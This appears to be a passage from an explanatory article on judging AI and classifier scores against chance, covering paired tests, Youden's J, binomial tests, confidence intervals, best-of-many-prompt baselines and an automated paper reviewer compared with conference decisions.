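On the MEDEC notes, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest rates of classifying both notes in a pair correctly, between 4.5% and 5.9%. One of them, Gemma 3-4B, flags nearly every note.

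The models' biases also changed with the language. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. UltraMedical 8B flagged 55% of the notes in one English set and 27% of the Japanese ones. A threshold or prompt tuned on English notes may therefore make results worse in other languages.

Zhang and Beheshti asked models for a quotation to support each verdict, and checked the quotations in pairs where the models flagged both twins as faulty. On the MEDEC notes, the quotation from the faulty note matched the inserted error in about 70% of these pairs, against 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. In 38%, the models also quoted the corresponding sentence from the clean twin. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models can find the relevant sentence but can't judge it. This may overstate the models' ability, because the inserted errors are mostly wrong diagnoses or treatments,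 and a model that always quotes the diagnosis would match many of them without detecting an error.

None of the 15 is among the strongest models of late 2026. The only commercial model in the study was GPT-5 mini, released by OpenAI in August 2025 and tested only on the MEDEC notes. It had a both-correct rate of 42.3% and a balanced accuracy of 0.69, while the best of the 15 had a both-correct rate of 24.3% on the same notes. Myles and colleagues reached an accuracy of 78.5% on MEDEC with the full GPT-5, which would guarantee a both-correct rate of at least 57% on a fully paired set. The study is therefore useful for judging models a hospital could run on its own computers in 2025, but it provides little evidence about the best ones it could rent now.

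### Does a score below 25% mean worse than random?

Zhang and Beheshti describe the 13 models as below the level of random pairwise discrimination. They are below a coin toss, but a coin toss is only one of many no-skill systems. A program that answers "error" at random with probability s flags the faulty note with probability s and clears the clean one with probability 1 − s, so its expected both-correct rate is

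s(1 − s)

| Share of notes flagged at random | Both correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 21% | 49% | 9% | 21% |
| 90% | 9% | 81% | 1% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

None of the four programs has any skill, but only the first reaches 25%. Gemma 3-4B flags about 93% of the notes, and a program that flags 93% at random would score 6.5% on average. Gemma's 4.6% is slightly below that and 20 points below the coin, but most of the 20-point gap comes from its tendency to answer "error".

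Zhang and Beheshti partly allow for this. They limit the 25% figure to test sets with equal numbers of faulty and clean notes. For the Japanese set, where 64% of notes are faulty, they use 22.9%, the score of a program that flags 64% of notes at random. But every pair contains one note of each kind, whatever the mix in the whole set, so the baseline depends on how often the program flags notes rather than on how common errors are. A program that flags notes by coin flip would score 25% on the Japanese pairs too.

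Averaging across prompts can hide the bias. Qwen 3-8B flagged 14% of the MEDEC notes in both runs with the cautious prompt and about 85% in both runs with the neutral one, which averages to a balanced-looking 50%. Random flagging at those rates would give a both-correct rate of about 12%, close to the model's 11.2%.

**Subtracting the reversals.** A no-skill program gets as many pairs both wrong as both right, because s(1 − s) is also the chance of missing the faulty note and flagging the clean one. The difference between the two rates is therefore zero at any flag rate. For other systems, it can be read off the table of outcomes:

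sensitivity = both correct + both flagged

specificity = both correct + both cleared

The four outcomes add up to 1, so adding these two lines gives 1 + both correct − both wrong. Hence

both correct − both wrong = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = J

This holds whether or not the two answers are independent. J was above zero for 14 of the 15 models and just below it for Mistral 7B, at −0.003. The average was about 0.08. Most models had very little skill, and several had none that the test could show, but there is no sign that they were worse than random.

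J also distinguishes models with the same both-correct rate. Llama 3.1-70B and UltraMedical 8B both got 20.0% of the pairs right, but UltraMedical reversed more than twice as many pairs as Llama, so its J is little more than half as high.

A system without skill has an expected J of zero whatever its bias, but a strong bias still lowers the J of a system that has some skill. On the English MedErrBench notes, Llama 3.1-70B with the neutral prompt caught every error in one run but cleared only 8.9% of the clean notes, for a J of 0.09. With the cautious prompt, the same model caught 76.0% of the errors and cleared 61.5% of the clean notes in the same set, for a J of 0.38. Its both-correct rate over the four runs ranged from 9.0% to 45.2%. The low end reflects the neutral-prompt run, since a model that clears 8.9% of the clean notes can't get more than about 9% of the pairs right.

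### Why twins get the same answer

Multiplying sensitivity by specificity overestimated how often each of the 15 models got both answers in a pair right, on all four test sets. On average, the real rate was 0.73 times the predicted one. Zhang and Beheshti call the ratio of real to predicted the independence ratio, and use it to detect answers that depend on each other within a pair.

We should expect such dependence from any system that reads the notes, because twins share nearly all of their text. Suppose half of the pairs in a test are about surgery, and a program flags every note about surgery and no others. It flags half of the notes, as a coin flip would on average, but it always gives twins the same answer, so its both-correct rate is 0. More generally, if a system flags both members of a pair with the same probability p, and p differs between pairs, its expected both-correct rate is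 s(1 − s) minus the variance of p. A system that can't distinguish the twins therefore has an expected both-correct rate of at most 25%, and usually less.

Scores above 25% are better evidence, though not proof. A program that flags any note with a rare diagnosis would give opposite answers to the two notes in many pairs. If the rare diagnosis is the wrong one in half of the pairs, the program could get those pairs right and reverse the others, so its J would be 0.

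The same arithmetic complicates relative consistency, a measure that Johnson and Marasović propose. It compares a model's both-correct rate with the rates possible at the same accuracy, and a high position in that range counts as a good sign. In their example with 100 pairs, one model answers 130 of the 200 items correctly and gets both items right in 45 pairs, and another answers 150 items correctly and gets both right in 55 pairs. The first has a relative consistency of 93.0% and the second 37.1%. But at a fixed accuracy, the difference between the numbers of both-correct and both-wrong pairs is also fixed, so every extra both-correct pair comes with an extra both-wrong pair. The first model gets both items wrong in 15 pairs and the second in only 5. Johnson and Marasović grant that the second is the better model to use, and offer the measure for comparing training methods.

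### Vulnerable code and its repaired twin

Software security has used paired tests for longer than medicine has. When programmers fix a security hole, the old and repaired versions of the function (a self-contained piece of code) form a pair. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) built a benchmark called PrimeVul from such pairs and counted the same four outcomes. In its best result, GPT-4 classified both versions correctly in 12.94% of pairs, against 22.70% for a simulated random guesser, and the paper concluded that GPT-4 did no better than guessing. But GPT-4 reversed both labels in only 8.33% of pairs, against 24.65% for the guesser. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones gives +4.6 points for GPT-4 and −2.0 for the guesser, so GPT-4 was slightly ahead.

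In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested 68 models, including several commercial ones from well after GPT-4, on 1,000 pairs. They report that 65 of the 68 scored below the 25% expected from coin flips, but they reject the coin as a baseline for the reason given above. Their "net score" is the both-correct rate minus the reversal rate, which equals J. *AEGIS* (2026), a system for finding vulnerabilities, uses the same difference under the name VP-S.

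The last column below divides the both-correct pairs by all pairs in which the model gave the twins different answers.

| Model | Both correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both wrong | Net score | Right when answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.217 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.158 | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.095 | 65% |
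| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.092 | 85% |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 50% |

Claude Opus 4.8's both-correct rate is 7 points below the 25 percent expected from coin flips, because it usually gives the original and repaired versions the same answer. When its two answers differ, both are correct nine times in ten. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, has a higher both-correct rate only because it gives different answers more often, and Opus is well ahead on the net score.

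The net score was indistinguishable from zero for 37 of the 68 models, and these 37 models flagged anywhere from 3% to 100% of the functions. All but four of the 68 gave both twins the same answer more often than they would have if their answers were independent, and three of those four flagged nearly every function. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text the twins share determines the verdict.

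The models are not the only cause of low scores on such pairs. Some functions are dangerous only because of how other parts of the program use them, which the model can't see, and nobody measured how well people do on these pairs. Wrong labels matter even more. The PrimeVul paper checked 50 functions labeled vulnerable in an older collection, VulnPatchPairs, and found that only 36% were. If the other 64% and their twins are all harmless, a perfect reader would call both functions in those pairs safe and be marked wrong on one, so it would get both right on only about 36% of pairs.

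Giving a model both twins together can also reveal the answer. The repaired function was the longer one in 87.5% of the pairs, because repairs tend to add checks, and a model can use this directly only if it has both functions. In *TREAT* (2025), GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of the pairs right on a version of the PrimeVul task that presents both functions together. None of the seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tried got more than 18% of PrimeVul pairs right when judging one function at a time. A both-correct rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports whether the model was given the twins together.

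### Groups of four

Some tests with images extend the pair to a group. *Winoground* (2022) has 400 groups, each with two images and two captions that use largely the same words. The model scores how well each image matches each caption. It earns the text score if the right caption scores higher for both images, the image score if the right image scores higher for both captions, and the group score if it does both.

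*Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) gives the chance levels as 1/4 for the text score, 1/4 for the image score and 1/6 for the group score. The text score requires two separate comparisons, and a guessing model gets each one right half the time. The group score requires the two correct image-caption pairs to get the two highest scores. There are six ways to choose two scores out of four, so the chance is 1/6. It is not 1/4 times 1/4, because the text and image scores use the same four numbers.

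*NaturalBench* (2024) also uses two images, but with two questions, each of which has a different answer for each image. A yes-or-no group therefore requires four answers, and coin flips get all four right 1 time in 16, or 6.25%. Two of the correct answers are "yes" and two are "no", so a program that answers "yes" at random with probability s gets the whole group right with probability s²(1 − s)², which is 0.8% at s = 0.9. People got over 90% of the individual questions right.

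Bias can push a group score below chance, just as it can a pair score. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, has a group score of 9.0% on Winoground, below the 16.7% expected from random scoring. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) traces much of the loss to content that the two members of a pair share. If one image gets high scores with both captions, the model picks it for both and fails the group. A scoring method that cancels the shared content raised CLIP's group score to 31.0% and left its text score at 31.0%.

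The improvement over chance is smaller than the difference between the two figures, because the new method also raises the baseline. A model that passes the text score now passes the whole group automatically, so the chance level for the group score rises from 1/6 to 1/4. CLIP's 31.0% is 6 points above that.

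## How far above chance a score must be

A chance level is a long-run average. Someone who answers two-option questions by tossing a coin will average 50%, but their scores on single tests will vary around that, and widely if the tests are short. On a 20-question test, they will score 70% or higher (at least 14 correct) about one time in 17.

Neuroscientists often judge programs that decode brain signals against the 50% expected by chance, without considering the size of the test. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, showed why this is a problem. They split random noise into two arbitrary classes and trained standard classifiers to tell them apart. Accuracy reached 70% or more on small datasets, even though there was nothing to learn.

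### The binomial test

If a system guesses uniformly among k options on n questions, the probability of exactly i right answers is

P(i) = C(n, i) × (1/k)ⁱ × (1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. The binomial test adds up these probabilities from the observed score to n. The sum, called the p-value, is the probability that a guesser would do at least this well. By convention, researchers call a score significant if the p-value is at most 5%. The test is one-sided because it counts only high scores.

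Random guessing on 100 two-option questions gets 58 or more right 6.7% of the time and 59 or more right 4.4% of the time, so the threshold at the 5% significance level is 59. On 120 four-option questions, the length of one benchmark of research ideas, guessing gets an average of 30 right and the threshold is 39.

| Questions | Needed with two options | Needed with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 9 (45%) |
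| 100 | 59 (59%) | 33 (33%) |
| 200 | 113 (56.5%) | 61 (30.5%) |
| 500 | 269 (53.8%) | 142 (28.4%) |

Combrisson and Jerbi print a larger table of thresholds that neuroscientists can use. Its entries are one right answer lower than those here, for example 58.0% for 100 two-class items, because a system has to exceed them. In the caption, Combrisson and Jerbi call these entries the minimum needed, which is slightly too lenient.

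This form of the test rules out only uniform guessing. In the running example, the program that flags a quarter of the notes at random gets 700 right on average. Its p-value in a binomial test against 50% is practically zero, although it has no skill. Testing against the constant answer's 90% has the opposite problem, because the example's system has skill but fails with 870 right answers.

A permutation test, which Combrisson and Jerbi also describe, avoids both mistakes. The evaluator keeps the system's answers, shuffles the answer key among the notes thousands of times, and counts how often a shuffled key gives a score at least as high as the real one. Shuffling breaks any link between the answers and the notes but keeps the numbers of faulty notes and flags the same. The system in the running example flags 150 notes. Under a shuffled key, about 15 of these count as faulty, and seldom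 more than 22, whereas 60 are faulty under the real key, far more than luck can explain.

### An interval around an accuracy

A p-value doesn't show how good a system is. A confidence interval gives a range for its true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error next to every score s:

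standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

95% interval = s ± 1.96 × standard error

For 59 right out of 100, the standard error is 4.9 points and the 95% interval runs from 49.4% to 68.6%. The interval includes 50% even though 59 passes the one-sided binomial test, because it leaves 2.5% in each tail while the test puts all 5% in the upper tail. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many questions.

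This formula fails on small tests. A model that answers all 20 questions correctly has a standard error of zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that on 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval:

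(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy instead of the observed one. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the interval is 83.9% to 100%. For 59 out of 100, it is 49.2% to 68.1%, close to the simple formula's result.

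Human baselines need confidence intervals too, because people usually answer far fewer items than models do. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used Wilson intervals to compare people with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. In the sentiment tasks, one person per language labelled roughly 40 texts. The Norwegian annotator scored 85.0% and the best model 75.0%, but the interval around the annotator's score runs from 71% to 93%, so it includes the model's score. The Arabic annotator scored 95.0%, with an interval of 84% to 99%, which excludes the best model's 77.5%.

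The meaning of such an interval depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, warns that common analyses can conflate different notions of performance. If a model always gives the same replies, its accuracy on a fixed set of 100 questions is known exactly, and the uncertainty is about how it would do on other questions of the same kind.

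### The smaller class limits the precision

Balanced accuracy averages two rates measured on separate groups of items, n₁ positives and n₀ negatives. If the items are independent, the variances of the two rates add, and the average halves the resulting standard error:

standard error = ½ × √(sens(1 − sens)/n₁ + spec(1 − spec)/n₀)

In the running example, the faulty notes contribute 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.0024 to the sum under the root, and the clean notes contribute 0.9 × 0.1 / 900 = 0.0001. The standard error of the balanced accuracy is therefore ½ × √0.0025 = 0.025, or 2.5 points, and the 95% interval around 75% runs from about 70% to 80%. The standard error of the accuracy is only 1.1 points.

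The 100 faulty notes account for 96% of the variance. Increasing the number of clean notes from 900 to 10,000 would reduce the standard error only from 2.50 to 2.45 points, while adding 100 faulty notes would reduce it to 1.80. A test with 1,000 items can therefore be about as precise as one with 100.

The threshold for beating chance is also higher for balanced accuracy, because sensitivity is measured on only the 100 positive notes. On the 1,000 notes in the running example, guessing by coin toss exceeds an accuracy of about 52.6% one time in twenty. The corresponding threshold for balanced accuracy is 54.3%.

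*Classifier uncertainty* collected 24 published classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, with test sets of 8 to 350 items. The original papers reported uncertainty for only one of them. One classifier estimates the purity of cocaine samples, which can affect a prison sentence. It recognised all 26 high-purity samples and 6 of the 8 low-purity ones. The published specificity of 75% is based on those eight samples, and the plausible range runs from 43% to 95%. At 43%, the classifier would call most low-purity samples high.

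Matched pairs need a different formula, because the two notes or functions in a pair are not independent. Each pair adds 1 to the sum if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong, and 0 otherwise. Youden's J is the average of these values, so for m pairs

standard error of J = √((both correct + both wrong − J²) / m)

On the 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, Claude Opus 4.8 got both right in 17.7% and both wrong in 1.9%, for a J of 0.158. The formula gives a standard error of 0.013, while treating all 2,000 functions as independent would give 0.021. The standard error is smaller for pairs because the model usually gives both functions the same answer, so exactly one is right and the score varies less.

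### Posterior distributions and cross-validation

In 2010, Brodersen and colleagues proposed reporting balanced accuracy with its posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible true value is given the results. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, then after c right answers and w wrong ones, the true accuracy follows a beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and w + 1.

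To get balanced accuracy, they gave sensitivity and specificity a beta distribution each. In the running example these are Beta(61, 41) for the 60 errors caught and 40 missed, and Beta(811, 91) for the 810 clean notes cleared and 90 flagged. A computer can draw a random value from each, average the two, and repeat this thousands of times. About 95% of the averages lie between 70% and 80%, the same range the formula above gives. The two methods differ on small classes. For the eight low-purity cocaine samples, the simple formula gives a specificity between 45% and 105%, while a beta distribution cannot go above 100%.

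In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into five parts, trains a classifier on four, tests it on the fifth, and rotates until each part has been the test set once. Many researchers then average the five accuracies and calculate an error bar from how much they vary. Brodersen and colleagues objected that this makes biased classifiers look better than they are and does not give a meaningful confidence interval.

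Researchers understate the error further when they repeat cross-validation with new random splits and treat every fold score as independent. Suppose a classifier gets 70% of 300 items right. Twenty rounds of five-fold cross-validation produce 100 fold scores, each based on 60 items. Treating them as 100 independent results gives a standard error of about 0.6 points, but the correct figure is about 2.6 points because retesting the same 300 items adds no new ones. *A high-precision synchronization and centroid-based framework for single-trial decoding*, a study of brain signals with three classes and 300 trials per person, makes this point. It sets the significance threshold at 115 right answers out of each person's 300 trials and doesn't test individual folds against it.

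A language model that was not trained on the test items doesn't need cross-validation, but evaluators often ask it each question several times and can make the same mistake of treating the results as independent. Miller advises averaging the replies to each question and then calculating the standard error across questions. Under simple assumptions about difficulty, asking every question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats reduces it by more than two thirds. Related questions aren't independent either. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was over three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

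### The best of many tries

Evaluators often try many prompts and report the best score. The best score from random guessing also rises with the number of tries, so *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) replaces the usual chance level with the expected accuracy of the best of t independent guessers.

Let F(x) be the probability that one guesser gets at most x answers right. All t guessers get at most x right with probability F(x)ᵗ, so the best of them gets exactly x right with probability F(x)ᵗ − F(x − 1)ᵗ. Multiplying by x, adding up over all x from 1 to n and dividing by the number of questions gives

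expected best accuracy = (1/n) × Σ x × (F(x)ᵗ − F(x − 1)ᵗ)

In a small example, two guessers each answer two questions with two options. One guesser gets at most 0 right with probability 1/4, at most 1 with probability 3/4, and at most 2 with certainty. The probabilities that both guessers stay within these limits are the squares, 1/16, 9/16 and 1. The better of the two therefore gets 0 right with probability 1/16, 1 with probability 8/16 and 2 with probability 7/16. The better guesser's expected number right is 22/16, an accuracy of 69%, compared with 50% for a single guesser.

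On 100 two-option questions, the best score among ten random guessers averages between 57% and 58%. On 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average that high.

Yauney and Mimno tested six small models on 16 tasks, with up to 200 examples per task and 200 different prompts. They also applied the new baseline to results that two other teams had published.

| Results | Above the usual chance level | Also above the best of t guessers | No longer above chance |
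|---|---|---|---|
| Own tests, 200 prompts | 255 | 199 | 56 (22.0%) |
| BIG-bench Hard, 10 prompts | 152 | 147 | 5 (3.3%) |
| BIG-bench Lite, 10 prompts | 116 | 109 | 7 (6.0%) |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, 320 prompt formats | 51 | 46 | 5 (9.8%) |

Of the 319 published results above the usual chance level, 17 fall below the stronger baseline. Far more fell below it in Yauney and Mimno's own tests because they deliberately chose a hard setting, with small models compressed to run on less memory.

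The baseline is the average score of the best of ten guessers, so the best of ten beats it about half the time. A significance test has to use the tail of the distribution instead. If ten guessers each answer 100 questions by coin toss, the probability that at least one gets 59 or more right is 36%, and the best of ten needs at least 64 to be significant at the 5% level. The formula can also be too strict, because prompts for the same model tend to produce similar answers, so ten prompts amount to fewer than ten independent tries.

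The formula also assumes that every try is a uniform guess, but prompts can change a model's bias, as they did with Qwen 3-8B on the MEDEC notes. On the running example, a no-skill system that flagged 14% of the notes with one prompt and 85% with another would have accuracies of 79% and 22%. Picking the better prompt gives 79%, while the best of two coin-tossers averages about 51%. The evaluator should therefore compare balanced accuracies when classes are uneven. In the ADHD study, for example, the highest of the 36 balanced accuracies was 52.6%, below the roughly 54% that the best of 36 coin-tossers would average on the same people.

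A better safeguard is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another. Yauney and Mimno split each task this way and used the chosen prompt's score on the first set to predict whether it would beat chance on the second. The prompt beat chance on the second set 73% of the time. Predictions based on the usual chance level were right 82% of the time, against 79% for the stronger baseline, but only because the usual level nearly always predicted success. Its balanced accuracy was 0.67, against 0.80 for the stronger baseline.

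Few papers report what readers need to make the correction. In a sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference, three reported the best score over several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of prompts tried. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published scores of embedding models with scores from other plausible prompts, and found that most published scores were above the median score from those prompts.

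Selection inflates the scores of skilled systems too. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied leaderboards, where the top model leads partly through skill and partly through luck. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, ranked all 173 models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After scaling this gap to the full test, they estimated that the two leaders' 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen models share the leading tier because the test can't reliably rank them.

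### Significant differences that don't matter

On a long test, a tiny advantage over chance can be statistically significant. CUSP, for example, has 6,411 questions about scientific discoveries. If every question had two equally common answers, a score just over 51% would pass the binomial test. The rescaled score would be only 0.02, so the system would be nearly useless for most purposes.

A short test often fails to detect a real advantage over chance. A system with a true accuracy of 55% scores at least 59 out of 100 only about 24% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 60% does so about 62% of the time. A result "not significantly above chance" is therefore weak evidence of no skill unless the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a useful amount of skill.

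The practical value of beating chance depends on the alternatives, such as a doctor, a cheaper model or always giving the same answer, and on the consequences of mistakes. A system that beats a coin toss by ten percentage points with a p-value of one in a million may still be worse than the software a hospital already uses.

### Scores reliably below chance

Guessing by coin flip gets 41 or fewer out of 100 questions right only 4.4% of the time. A score well below 41 is as hard to explain by luck as one well above 59. With two classes, it is also just as informative, because reversing the answers of a system that is right 30% of the time on balanced data gives 70%. With four options the gain is smaller, since a wrong answer rules out only one option. Even if a system is always wrong, guessing among the other three options gives 33%.

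A score far below chance should first be checked for swapped labels, for example "error" coded as 0 in the answer key and 1 in the scoring program. Unparsed answers are another common cause, and probably explain Vicuna-7B's 3.9% on LegalBench's yes-or-no tasks.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the knowledge needed to teach young children to read, shows how much a score can depend on the treatment of replies that the scoring program can't read. The program could read 97 of the 137 multiple-choice replies from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 52 of those (53.6%) were right. After a language model read the other 40, the score was 67 out of 137 (48.9%). Counting those 40 as wrong would have given 38.0%.

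Cross-validation can also push a score below chance. If a dataset has 50 items in each of two classes, and each item is tested with a classifier trained on the other 99, the training data always contain 49 items of the tested item's class and 50 of the other. A classifier that only predicts the more common class in its training data is therefore wrong every time and scores 0%.

Some tests deliberately select questions that models get wrong, which can push scores below chance. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether models could spot grammatical errors in 30 languages, with 50 faulty and 50 correct sentences in each. Linguists wrote the sentences, kept only those that at least two of five chosen models misjudged, and then took the hardest of these. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a Matthews correlation of 0.36 and was right about 68% of the time. Qwen 3-235B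 had −0.34, which corresponds to judging roughly a third of the sentences correctly.

Burkert and colleagues checked that they had read Qwen's replies correctly, and they attribute the low scores to how the sentences were selected. A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the five models had no skill, and each judged every sentence by a coin toss but repeated its answer when asked again. Keeping only sentences that at least two models got wrong would leave an average of 2.9 wrong answers out of five, or 42% accuracy. Choosing the hardest sentences would lower accuracy further.

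Qwen 3-235B was not one of the five, but it probably makes many of the same mistakes. When Burkert and colleagues rescored every model on sentences chosen without a given developer's model, Meta's models gained 0.11 in Matthews correlation relative to the others, while Google's gained 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01. The scores therefore measure performance on sentences that models tend to get wrong, and shouldn't be taken as error rates on ordinary text.

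A misleading cue can also push scores below chance without any such selection. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether language models assign lower probability to impossible events than to improbable ones. On one kind of comparison, six models scored between 23% and 36%, where guessing would give 50%. The impossible sentences in that comparison used words related to the rest of the sentence and the improbable ones did not, so a model that relies on word association picks the wrong one.

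### Two small models on a data-structures exam

Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, tested four older models on exams from Tel Aviv University. The number of options (k) varied, so they averaged 1/k over the multiple-choice questions and got a chance level of 28%. GPT-4o scored 56.71% and Claude 3.5 scored 61.53%, both far above chance. The two smaller models, LLaMA 3 8B and Mathstral 7B, scored 31.01% and 21.94%. Gabay and colleagues conclude that neither was significantly above guessing, but they report no significance test.

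The published percentages are consistent with 170 multiple-choice questions, each asked ten times, five with a plain prompt and five with an instruction to work step by step. If the ten replies to a question were always the same, there would be only 170 independent results, and the threshold would be 58 right answers, or 34%. LLaMA's 31.01% is below that. If every reply were an independent guess, there would be 1,700 results, the threshold would be about 30%, and LLaMA would pass. The right threshold is between the two and depends on how often LLaMA repeated itself, so it is unclear whether LLaMA beat chance. The paper's introduction also gives it a lower score, 27.851%, which is almost exactly chance level.

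Mathstral scored six points below chance, a gap far too large to be bad luck over 1,700 independent guesses. Unreadable replies may explain it, because Gabay and colleagues required an exact match with the correct option. If about a fifth of the replies were unreadable and the rest were guesses, the score would be about 22%.

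## Two-class expert tasks: judging papers and forecasting discoveries

Large conferences accept or reject each paper after peer review, and they reject most. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, built a program called the Automated Reviewer to predict these decisions. They needed it to grade papers by their AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes up the results. OpenAI's language model o4-mini writes five separate reviews of a paper. It then acts as the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the others' opinions, and answers "accept" or "reject".

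The test papers came from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its decisions. One set had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which the model may have seen in training. The other had papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended.

For a human comparison, Lu and colleagues used the consistency experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference. In 2021 the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. The human row below shows how well one committee's decisions match the other's.

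| | Accepts papers that the key accepts | Accepts papers that the key rejects | Accuracy | Always rejecting | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 73% | about 73% | 0.66 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 65% | 65% | 0.69 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 52% | 63% | 56% | 0.66 |

With "accept" as the positive class, the first column is sensitivity and the second is the false-alarm rate, also called the false positive rate.

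On the older papers, the Automated Reviewer has the same accuracy as rejecting every paper would, because about half of its "accept" verdicts (49.8%, by the published rates) were right.

The human committees were no more accurate than a rule that rejects every paper. Lu and colleagues don't give the share of NeurIPS papers accepted, but it can be estimated from the other figures in the human row. If π is that share, the accuracy equation 0.73 = 0.48π + 0.83(1 − π) puts it at 29%, and the human F1 of 0.49 puts it at 26%. Allowing for rounding, both fit a share of about 27%, so rejecting every paper would have scored about 73%, the same as a committee.

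The Automated Reviewer and the committees have about the same balanced accuracy, well above the 0.50 for giving every paper the same verdict. But the Automated Reviewer is more lenient, which balanced accuracy doesn't show. On the 2025 papers, it accepted 52% of the rejected papers and turned down 17% of the accepted ones. The committees accepted 17% of the rejected papers and turned down 52% of the accepted ones.

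Accuracy can distinguish the committees from the Automated Reviewer, because rejected papers outnumber accepted ones and leniency therefore lowers the score more. If the committees' error rates stayed the same on the 2025 test set, where 44% of papers were accepted, a committee would score 68%, five points more than the Automated Reviewer.

Lu and colleagues give a margin of error of ±0.04 for the balanced accuracy of 0.69 but ±0.10 for the accuracy of 0.65. With 1,000 papers, both margins should be about ±0.03, and a margin of ±0.10 would correspond to about 90 papers. The accuracies and error rates may therefore come from a smaller sample than the balanced accuracies. Lu and colleagues read the fall in balanced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.66 as a possible sign that the model had seen some of the older decisions, but the fall is within all of these margins.

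### Precision and F1 at a real acceptance rate

ICLR accepted 32% of submissions in 2025, compared with 44% in the test set. Withdrawn papers, which never get a decision, may explain the difference. The table applies the published error rates to 1,000 submissions, 320 of them accepted.

| | Papers it accepts | Of these, accepted by the conference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 269 | 154 | 57% |
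| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 rates | 572 | 266 | 46% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 rates | 619 | 266 | 43% |
| Accepting everything | 1,000 | 320 | 32% |

An "accept" from the Automated Reviewer raises the odds that a paper is good enough for ICLR, but ICLR would still probably reject it. The reviewer's rejections are more informative. At the 2025 rates, it rejects 381 papers, of which the conference accepted only 54, so 86% of its rejections are right, compared with 77% of a committee's.

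The AI reviewer would be more useful for spotting weak papers than for choosing the programme, because it accepts nearly twice as many papers as the conference has room for. It also gives each paper an overall score from 1 to 10, so an evaluator could correct the excess by accepting only the 32% of papers it scores highest. Its mistakes would then be directly comparable with those of a committee that accepts a similar share.

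Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer beats the committees on F1, with 0.62 and 0.67 against 0.49, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). This proves little, because F1 rises with the share of accepted papers. Accepting every paper would score 0.52 on the older ICLR set, where 35% of papers are accepted, and 0.61 on the other set, where 44% are, so it would also beat the committees on both.

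If the Automated Reviewer's error rates held on the NeurIPS papers, 27% of which were accepted, its F1 would be 0.54 at the older rates and 0.51 at the 2025 rates. Most of its lead comes from the mix of papers. The rest arises because F1 favors lenient systems when positives are rare. Accepting every one of those papers would score 0.43.

The best-known result in the *Nature* paper also needs a baseline. Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by the AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so three picked at random would include 2.1 accepted papers on average, and at least one 97% of the time. One out of three is below the workshop's acceptance rate, although three typical submissions would have one or none accepted about 22% of the time.

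Newer reviewing systems have higher accuracies. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 650 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2026. It matched the conference's decision 76.2% of the time when run on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and 67.2% on MiniMax M2.7. Another system, Stanford Reviewer, scored 71.1%.

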